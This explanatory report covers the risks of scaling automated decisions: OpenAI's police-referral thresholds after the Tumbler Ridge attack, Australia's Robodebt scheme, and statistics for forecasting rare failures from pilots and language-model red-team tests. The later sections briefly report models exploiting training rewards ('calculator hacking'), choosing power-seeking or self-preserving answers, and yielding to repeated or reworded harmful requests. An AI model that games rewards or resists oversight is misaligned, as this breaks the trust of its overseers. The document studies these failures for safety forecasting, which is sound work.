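| Review time per week | 13,440 hours | 40,120 hours |
| Reviewers needed | about 450 | about 1,340 |

With the looser threshold, reviewers find 80 more real threats and their workload triples. Finding each additional threat takes about 2,000 extra reviews, or more than 330 hours. The two thresholds may be close together on the software's scale, because far more conversations are slightly suspicious than very suspicious.

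If the number of users doubled and OpenAI kept the stricter threshold and the same 450 reviewers, each case would get five minutes instead of ten. Reviewers might then miss threats that the software had caught, so growth could cause a missed referral. In the June case, by contrast, staff had time to deliberate.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is about 15 a week. The company said the referrals were helping disrupt violent plots.

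The number of referrals is hard to interpret. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no list of countries and no count of arrests or charges. Even with an earlier figure, an increase could mean that ChatGPT had more users, the software flagged a larger share of them, reviewers had become less strict or more people were planning violence. Only the outcomes of the referrals could show whether the new criterion is better than the old one.

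OpenAI publishes more about other contacts with the authorities. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter as the violence referrals. The difference is unsurprising because US law obliges companies to report child exploitation material once they know of it. Reviewers can also usually recognise such material on sight, but they cannot tell from a conversation about violence what the user will do.

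To support its claim about disrupted plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have prevented a murder, or it may have led to a man being jailed only for things he typed, and counting referrals doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

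OpenAI announced further measures at the end of October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if a user seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI will also publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the report will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing outcomes or error rates.

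### Missed threats, privacy and needless police visits

More referrals to the police could save lives. Eight people died in the Tumbler Ridge attack, which a call to the police eight months earlier might have prevented. Nobody can be sure, because the police would have had to find enough evidence to act on and then stop an attack that was still months away.

A mistaken referral also does harm. OpenAI has raised the concern that police may turn up to investigate someone who has broken no law. Van Dort adds that their arrival can startle people, and that the encounter can escalate until someone is seriously hurt. A user in a mental health crisis may be especially likely to react badly.

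A simple model shows how these costs trade off. Let *p* be the chance that a user will commit an attack, *q* the chance that a police visit would prevent it, *H* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm of a needless visit. A referral does more good than harm if:

*pqH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If *p* is 1% and *q* is 50%, the attack must be at least 198 times as harmful as a needless visit. Many people would accept that a school shooting meets this condition. But if a company refers everyone at this level of risk, then for every person who would have attacked, it will send the police to 99 who would not have. Someone who thinks police visits often traumatise people, or seldom prevent attacks, should want a much higher threshold for referral.

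The formula leaves out the loss of privacy, which affects more people than just the users OpenAI refers. Reviewers read the conversations of every flagged user, and other users may stop confiding in ChatGPT for fear that someone will read what they write. Some of these other users have violent thoughts they would never act on, and talking may help them.

Strict rules can also make a dangerous user harder to monitor. In a court filing in December 2026, OpenAI said that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had disliked ChatGPT's more cautious answers after updates in autumn 2025 and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI offered this as evidence that its safeguards worked, but the drop also left its reviewers with much less of her activity to examine in the months before the attack.

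Missed threats draw more public criticism than needless police visits, because a missed threat can become international news, while a needless visit is usually known only to the police and an embarrassed family. A company that responds mainly to public criticism will therefore tend to refer more and more people to the police, even if the additional referrals do more harm than good.

### Who should set the threshold

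David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, told reporters in February that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and called for a national minimum. The courts and Canada's parliament are now considering parts of the issue.

Thirty more survivors and relatives sued OpenAI in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia and the local school board also sued on 21 September. Their case begins with *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling about a psychotherapist's duty when a patient threatens someone (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has applied that duty to an AI company.

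On 7 December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. It argued that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Once a dozen employees have read a user's messages and discussed calling the police, however, the company's position is closer to a therapist's than its size suggests. The comparison still has limits, because a therapist has a few dozen patients and knows them, while OpenAI's reviewers see text from a stranger. Altman had earlier apologised in a local newspaper for not alerting the police.

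OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This is a reasonable defence of the model's individual answers but a weaker defence of the monitoring, because so many refusals are a warning sign, and software could easily count them.

The lawsuits could discourage companies from looking for threats. The province claims, among other things, that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If only that claim succeeds, a company that never looks for threats might be safer from lawsuits than one that looks and makes a mistake. A duty that applied to every chatbot company would avoid this.

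Outsiders may soon be able to judge the June decision for themselves. OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). On 3 December, a federal judge rejected a request to keep her conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions in the complaints and briefs that quote them. The parties still have to settle what happens to the complete logs.

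Canada's government introduced an online safety bill in June 2026. Section 51 of the bill (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026) would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, kill or seriously injure someone, and then direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. Companies would also have to describe any protocols they have for alerting the police and disclose how often they use them, according to *Bill C-34*, a guide by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

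The bill as introduced does not set the minimum threshold that Eby wanted. A company would have to disclose its criteria for contacting the police only "if any" exist, according to Epoch Times' opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. The article objects on privacy grounds that "crisis intervention services" might include the police, which would expose private conversations to them. The government's legal assessment, in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights that the bill engages.

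Van Dort proposes instead that companies report serious threats to a central tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. The experts would probably make better and more consistent decisions than company staff. But the proposal covers content that the companies' algorithms flag, so the experts would take on the work of reviewing it. At the stricter threshold in the example above, a single company would send the tipline about 80,000 cases a week, nearly all of them false alarms.

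Section 51 would move work to crisis services in a similar way. If ten million Canadians used ChatGPT each week and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal intent, the chatbot would direct 15,000 people a week to services that must have someone free to talk. The duty also begins only when a user "expresses" an intention, and some people who are planning an attack never do. OpenAI's revised criterion was meant to close that gap.

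## Robodebt and the removal of manual checks

As ChatGPT grew, OpenAI kept people in the process that decides whether to report a user, but Australia's Department of Human Services removed most of its staff from a similar process when it expanded its search for overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme became known as Robodebt and ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. A computer compared two sets of records and applied fixed rules, without machine learning, to calculate what a person owed.

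Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 cases a year. From September 2016, the online system began about 20,000 a week. Its central rule, which raised debts from average income alone, was unlawful from the start. Growth mattered because the department could handle that many cases only by removing the manual checks that had limited the damage.

### What officers used to check

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declare their earnings to the department, while employers report them to the tax office, normally as one total for the year. The department had compared the two records since 2004 and found roughly 300,000 mismatches a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government agencies.

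A mismatch could mean that a recipient had hidden income, that an employer had reported the wrong dates, or that the recipient had written "Maccas" for McDonald's. The department therefore ranked the mismatches by risk, and officers investigated the top 20,000. It didn't investigate the rest because doing so by hand cost too much.

| Step | Until mid-2015 | Online system from September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
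| Choosing cases | The 20,000 riskiest mismatches a year | The remaining mismatches, going back to 2010–11 |
| First contact | An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient if necessary | The system sent a letter telling the recipient to go online |
| Getting payslips | The officer demanded them from the recipient, then payroll records from the employer | The recipient had to find them |
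| Missing fortnightly figures | The officer could use an average as a last resort | The system used an average automatically |
| Raising the debt | The officer calculated it and decided on any penalty | The system calculated it, often added a 10% fee and sent the notice |

The department removed the checks in two stages. From July 2015, staff still handled each case, but they stopped asking employers for records and used an average if the recipient did not reply. In 2016, a year after this rule change, software took over most of the remaining work.

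Recipients now had to disprove a debt, often with payslips from five or six years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and only the department had the legal power to demand records from the others. The first letters gave people 21 days to respond and often went to old addresses, so some learned of the debt only when a debt collector contacted them.

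In 2022 the government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, to investigate the scheme. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the Commission's overview. The Commission found that staff had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to force people to respond online. The expected savings depended on keeping contact with officers to a minimum.

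### A debt that never existed

Income averaging spreads a person's total earnings evenly over the period the employer says they worked. To see how this can create a debt, suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $100 that fortnight.

A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly declares no income for that period and receives $6,500.

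Her employer reports that it paid her $26,000 and gives the whole year as her period of employment. The system divides $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been:

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50

The system therefore records an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. The 10% fee brings her bill to $6,435, almost everything she received, although she owes nothing.

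Correct dates would have prevented this, because the system would have placed all her earnings in the fortnights she worked. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

One of the complainants in Glenn's report, Ms H, had a similar experience. She left a job in November 2010 and then claimed benefits, but the tax data showed her working there all year. The system averaged her income, and she received a debt notice for $5,874.53. The department later reduced the debt to zero. Its own files already contained the date she left, which it had confirmed with her employer in December 2010.

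Averaging can also give the right answer or miss a real debt, as three people on the same invented benefit show:

| Situation | Real debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Works half the year and claims only in the other half | $0 | $5,850 |
| Claims all year, earns $600 every fortnight but declares $300 | $3,900 | $3,900 |
| Claims all year, earns $200 every second fortnight and declares nothing | $650 | $0 |

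Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many benefit recipients have irregular earnings. Peter Whiteford, an expert who prepared a report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that it suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Glenn asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts would be too high or too low, but it had not.

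### What the pilots left out

The department ran three trials before the full rollout. A 2015 pilot covered about 2,600 people, a staff-run phase then covered 100,000 mismatches, and a limited release of the online system began in July 2016 with about 1,000 people.

Staff handled the cases in the first two trials, so neither trial tested the online system. In the 100,000-case phase, everyone who responded spoke to an officer who could listen to explanations and enter the figures correctly. Under the rules Srivastava proposed for pilots, these results would not have counted in favour of a system that acted alone.

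The 100,000 cases were also riskier than those that came later. Glenn noted that the full rollout might therefore include more mismatches that were not debts. The Royal Commission said that the 20,000 files officers were already reviewing each year had probably yielded most of the overpayments, so the expansion added cases where there was less to recover.

The limited release did use the online system, but it was small and left out most people whom the department had identified as vulnerable, for example because of homelessness or mental illness. The department sensibly kept them out of the full rollout too. But it identified them with markers designed for job seekers, and someone who became vulnerable after leaving benefits might not have one. Ms C, another complainant, had no marker. She emailed the minister to say that she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal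 thoughts. The department later cut her debt from $4,386.09 to $507.55.

The department could nevertheless have predicted from its 2015 pilot that about 80% of assessments would rely on tax office data. Only 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figures, which left 20% who might supply their own. According to the Royal Commission, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system, had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017.

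Two other pilot results looked reassuring but were weak evidence that the debts were correct. Nearly 70% of cases ended in a debt, but that figure included debts based on averages, whether or not the person owed the money. Only 2% of people appealed, fewer than usual, but people who never received a letter were unlikely to appeal. By the time the department wrote its evaluation, reviewing officers had decided eight appeals and changed the debt in seven. Most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations, and eight appeals are too few to give an error rate, but they were a good reason to check a random sample of debts.

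The Royal Commission found that nobody had properly evaluated the pilot or the staff-run phase before the full rollout. The department also had not tested the screens with recipients, which it planned to do only in 2017. It went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week.

### An accurate calculation from incomplete information

Complaints and press reports multiplied at the end of 2016, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation. In April 2017, Glenn reported that the system could calculate debts accurately if recipients collected their income information and entered it properly. He had examined its rules and found they could handle complications such as leave payments, allowances and income credits.

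This finding was probably right, but it depended on a condition that most cases did not meet. The department reassessed the debts of six complainants in the report after they supplied more information or staff rechecked their files. Their total debt fell by 92%, from $20,597 to $1,717. This reduction is not typical, because people with large errors are more likely to complain. But it does show that an accurate formula can still produce large errors when the fortnightly figures are missing.

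Glenn also wrote that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the department). This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because it is also true of the $5,850 debt in the example, which the system calculates correctly from the only figure it has, the annual total.

About 20% of people turned out to owe nothing after they explained the mismatch, which also seemed reassuring because it was similar to the 17 to 26% under the old process. Glenn objected to critics who called this figure an error rate, and he was right that asking someone to explain a mismatch is not an error. But the figure leaves out people who owed nothing and never replied. The share without a debt should also have risen, because the new cases were less risky. Averaging may have kept it from rising by creating debts for people whom an officer would have cleared.

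Glenn recommended that the department evaluate the system comprehensively before expanding it further, and that any expansion be gradual. He also suggested that the department test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had not responded. This was the right test because it would have covered the cases that complaints and appeals missed.

The department restored some contact with recipients. *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019), the Ombudsman's follow-up report, reports that the department sent registered letters and attempted at least two phone calls before raising a debt against someone who had not replied. The share of debts that the department reduced or cancelled after people contacted it fell from about 16% to 8%, close to the average for its other debt programmes.

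That improved how the department treated people, but the figure still depended on recipients coming forward. The department wrote to 114,653 people about their right to a review, and only 707 asked for one. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone seven months after the follow-up report described a normal rate of corrections.

### Warnings about the law

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In November 2014, David Mason of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, called the proposal "flawed" because the law required income to be assessed for each fortnight, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department's lawyers raised the same concern.

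The proposal sent to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. It stated that the scheme needed no new legislation and, falsely, that it would not change how the government assessed income. In 2017, the Department of Social Services obtained new internal advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the advice cited no law or court decision supporting this.

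The Ombudsman saw both pieces of advice, but officials gave him a false explanation of why they differed. His report made a narrow finding about calculation and did not question whether averaging was legal. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, which helped protect the rule from scrutiny.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly set aside debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept the averaging rule. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the government neither asked for a final version nor acted on the draft.

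The scheme ended only after two recipients went to the Federal Court. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the period being averaged. On 19 November, the government announced it would stop relying on the averages alone.

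The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, but most of the debts came after that. Manthorpe counts 136,722 reviews that ended in a debt between July 2016 and January 2017, and 253,394 between February 2017 and October 2018.

### How growth multiplied the damage

A debt based only on an average would have been unlawful whether there were 20,000 cases, as before, or several hundred thousand. Under the old process, the employer's records usually supplied the missing facts, so officers rarely used averages. When they did, the recipient had often agreed that the figure matched their earnings.

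The following calculation separates the effect of volume from the effect of the missing checks. It assumes that officers under the old process relied on an average alone in 2% of cases, which is an invented figure. The 76% is the share from January 2017, and 783,000 is the number of cases the department planned for 2016–17:

| Cases per year | Debts from averages with the old checks (2%) | Debts from averages without them (76%) |
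|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 400 | 15,200 |
| 783,000 | 15,660 | about 595,000 |

Under these assumptions, higher volume and the loss of the checks each multiply the number of unlawful debts by nearly 40, and together by about 1,500. The department could not easily have raised the volume and kept the checks, because checking 783,000 cases in the old way would have taken about 39 times as many officers.

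The government had a legitimate reason to look at more cases. Some of the 280,000 mismatches it ignored each year must have been real overpayments, and asking people to explain a discrepancy is reasonable. The department could have automated the letters and the ranking while requiring an officer to obtain fortnightly figures before raising a debt. With that approach, it would have reviewed far fewer cases and recorded less money recovered.

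The promised savings also did not account for the cost of the work the software did not eliminate. So many people needed help with the online system that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff.

### Refunds, settlements and findings up to 2026

In 2020, the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the Royal Commission, it repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The original budget package had been expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

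The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. In June 2026, a court approved a further settlement, the largest for a class action in Australian history. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

About 125,000 robodebt victims will not pay tax on their compensation or have it counted as income when they claim benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed the necessary law in September (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that financed the class action has appealed over its share of the money, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

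The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. According to its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials who were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency did not refer either of them for prosecution because it had too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

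An evaluation of the pilot would probably have revealed how many debts relied on averages, but officials who were willing to mislead the cabinet and the Ombudsman might have hidden its results too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) therefore recommended measures that depend less on the department's honesty, including giving independent experts access to the rules behind automated decisions and creating a body with the power to audit such systems. It also recommended that the agency document whom it excludes from a compliance programme and what assumptions its savings estimates rest on. The government accepted all four recommendations, but the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still listed each as ongoing in November 2024.

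## Calculating in advance when a policy will fail

Nobody properly evaluated Robodebt's pilot before the rollout. An organisation that does study its pilot can calculate how many failures are still possible after a pilot with none, and forecast some failures that the pilot was too small to show. If people review the system's actions, the organisation can also calculate the volume at which reviewers will no longer keep losses within an acceptable limit.

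### How much a clean pilot rules out

Suppose a pilot handles 1,000 cases without a failure. If the true failure rate were 0.3% and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. Higher rates would make that even less likely, so the organisation can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%.

The general version is known as the rule of three. After *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. The table applies it to a deployment of a million cases:

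| Pilot cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

An organisation that can tolerate only ten failures in a million cases would need 300,000 cases without a failure before it expands, which few pilots provide.

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a similar problem in a hospital that moves low-risk patients to ordinary wards because it is short of beds with heart monitors. After six months, none of the 100 patients moved has had a cardiac arrest. This record is compatible with the policy being safe, but also with it harming as many as 3% of patients.

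The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that staff would have noticed any failure. A pilot can easily violate both assumptions. If 50 users each submitted 20 nearly identical cases, the 1,000 cases may provide little more information than 50 independent cases, which would raise the limit from 0.3% to nearly 6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study without adverse events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If staff notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

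An organisation may also want more than 95% confidence if a failure would be very harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is safe and treats releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. It calculates that the regulator needs at least 915 clean tests if an unsafe model would cause harm in 1 of 100 cases, and at least 92,097 if it would do so in 1 of 10,000. According to the paper, the smaller number is comfortably within reach of existing practice, but the larger one is not.

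Upper limits are poor estimates of what will happen, because the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that they can backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. Suppose the pilot's 1,000 cases could have revealed any of ten kinds of failure but showed none. The upper limit for all ten together is then 0.3%, the same as for each kind alone. Adding the ten separate limits would give 3%, which is ten times too high.

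### Measuring how close each query came to a failure

The rule of three uses only whether each case failed. Jones and colleagues get more information from a small test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability of producing a bad output, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. A query that produces a bad output once in 10,000 attempts and one that does so once in a billion will both almost certainly pass a single test, but the first is far more dangerous in a large deployment.

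Their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, either by asking it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
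4. Extend the line to rarer queries. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the highest score should be close to the one that only 1 query in 100,000 exceeds.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, one of which, the Gumbel, produces a straight line. Jones and colleagues give only an informal reason to expect the Gumbel type here, so the main evidence for the line is how well it fits the data.

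An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose the riskiest of 100 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, the probability has gone from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

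| Number of queries | Chance of a bad output from the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no bad outputs. According to the forecast, a deployment of a million queries will probably include one that produces a bad output about once in every 15 attempts. Anyone who finds that query can repeat it until it produces a bad output.

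Many slightly risky queries can also add up to a large risk. If a deployment receives *n* queries with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad output is:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the aggregate risk, meaning the chance of at least one harmful response, is 63%. To forecast this risk for a real deployment, Jones and colleagues take the probabilities for ordinary queries from test results and estimate those for the rarest queries from a line fitted to the results.

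### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a version of Claude trained only to be helpful to write 100,000 queries about each substance. They then made forecasts from random sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the actual results for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them.

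They compared the straight line with a simpler forecast, the log-normal baseline, which assumes that the scores of all queries follow a bell curve. The baseline estimates the scores of the rarest queries from the average and spread of the whole test set, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast.

| | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error for the riskiest query | about 50-fold | about 250-fold |
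| Forecasts for the riskiest query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Typical error for the share of highly risky queries, from 1,000 test queries | about 6-fold | about 11,000-fold |
| Typical error for aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | about 20-fold | about 330-fold |

The straight line was clearly more accurate than the baseline, especially for the share of highly risky queries, where small errors in the tail have large effects. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced its typical error for the riskiest query from about 100-fold to about 20-fold, while the baseline's error hardly changed.

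An error of 20-fold or 50-fold is still large. With a 20-fold error, the true figure behind a forecast of 1 in 10,000 could be 1 in 500 or 1 in 200,000. For safety, the 34% of forecasts that were too low matter most, because they would give a developer false confidence. A developer could allow for this by multiplying every forecast by a safety factor, but the factor would have to be large.

Most of these results concern the probability that a model outputs one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues submitted each query at least 100 times and checked the answers for a key ingredient or method. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The method also worked on another kind of failure, where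 a system prompt leads the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

### Later tests on newer models

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on eleven newer open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in the moderation data of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

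This test is harsh because it uses only 44 prompts, less than half of the smallest set that Jones and colleagues used, and because the factors describe each model's worst deployment size. But more data did not steadily improve the forecasts. Using a similar score, Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts for ten times as many prompts as they had tested. Their forecasts were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000.

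Forecasts can be too low because the line curves beyond the tested range, or because the test set lacks a rare but dangerous kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum built an artificial example of the second problem, in which 0.32% of prompts were specially optimised attacks. At that rate, a random test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attack, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains no attack, the ten highest test scores provide no information about attacks, and fitting the line differently cannot correct the forecast.

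One proposal is to fine-tune the model until its risk scores follow the line. In the artificial example, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, gentler fine-tuning reduced it about threefold. Earlier attempts had damaged the models so badly that most of their replies consisted of asterisks.

Asking a model the same query thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, developed another way to estimate how likely the query is to produce a harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the query repeatedly.

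Angell and colleagues also showed why testing one answer per query is weak. When the model Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of 313 harmful requests succeeded. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% succeeded at least once. Harmless rewording could also change the probability of success by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised it from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A test set with only one wording of each request can therefore miss much of the risk.

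Estimates from a test set of 30% of the reworded requests were good predictors of the worst case in the deployment set, which was the other 70%. But this was an easy forecast, because the deployment set was little more than twice as large, and a random split puts versions of the same request in both sets.

### What if the users change?

Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that users may find new uses for a model and attackers may adapt to it.

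Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured the effect of changes in users' messages on a different kind of forecast at OpenAI. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave, they had it write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and counted how often it misbehaved. After the release, they compared these forecasts with the new model's actual behaviour.

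The predicted and actual rates agreed well across 60 comparisons from three releases, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in the model's training rewards. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. If the simulation had been perfect, changes in users' conversations between the two releases would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. This suggests that it is reasonable to assume users stay the same from one release to the next in the same consumer product. It is weak evidence for a company that plans to open a pilot to the public or enter a new country, because ChatGPT already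 had hundreds of millions of users and the study excluded business customers.

Such simulations also cannot find very rare failures. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at about 0.003%, the same upper limit that the rule of three gives after 100,000 conversations without a failure. A failure just below that rate could still occur about 30 times in a million conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites this inability to detect rare failures as a reason to develop separate methods for them. A developer could replay real conversations to estimate the more common failures and use the straight line for the rarest, but should distrust the line wherever new users will bring new kinds of queries.

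### The volume at which review stops being enough

For failures that an organisation already knows about, the more pressing question is how many cases its reviewers can protect. Srivastava derives a limit for policies under which staff review a random sample of cases before the actions take effect. It needs five inputs:

- *B*, the number of cases staff can review each day
- *r*, the reviewers' recall, meaning the share of unsafe cases they catch among those they review
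- *q*, the share of all cases that are unsafe
- *l*, the average loss from each unsafe case that gets through
- *A*, the loss the organisation will accept in a year

Suppose the system handles *V* cases a day, more than staff can review. The cases include *qV* unsafe ones, and reviewers catch *qrB* of them. The other *q*(*V* − *rB*) get through and cost *l* each, so the expected loss in a year is 365*ql*(*V* − *rB*). This loss stays within *A* as long as *V* is no higher than:

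maximum volume = *rB* + *A* / (365*ql*)

The first term is the volume that review effectively makes safe, and the second is the volume the organisation could accept leaving unreviewed. If the result is lower than *B*, staff can review every case, so the formula no longer applies. The limit is then *A* / (365*ql*(1 − *r*)), because only the reviewers' misses get through.

With the figures from Srivastava's refund example, the first term is 0.85 × 600, or 510, and the second is 300,000 / (365 × 0.01 × 200), or about 411. The maximum volume is therefore about 921 cases a day.

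| Cases per day | Yearly loss without review | Containment needed | Containment achieved | Yearly loss with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (pilot) | $219,000 | 0% | 85% | $32,850 |
| 920 | $671,600 | 55.3% | 55.4% | $299,300 |
| 1,644 (planned) | $1,200,120 | 75% | 31% | $827,820 |

At the planned volume, staff would have to review 1,451 cases a day, about 2.4 times as many as they can now.

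Changing one input at a time shows which assumptions the limit depends on:

| Change | Maximum cases per day |
|---|---|
| None | about 921 |
| 2% of cases are unsafe instead of 1% | about 715 |
| 0.5% of cases are unsafe | about 1,332 |
| Reviewers catch 60% instead of 85% | about 771 |
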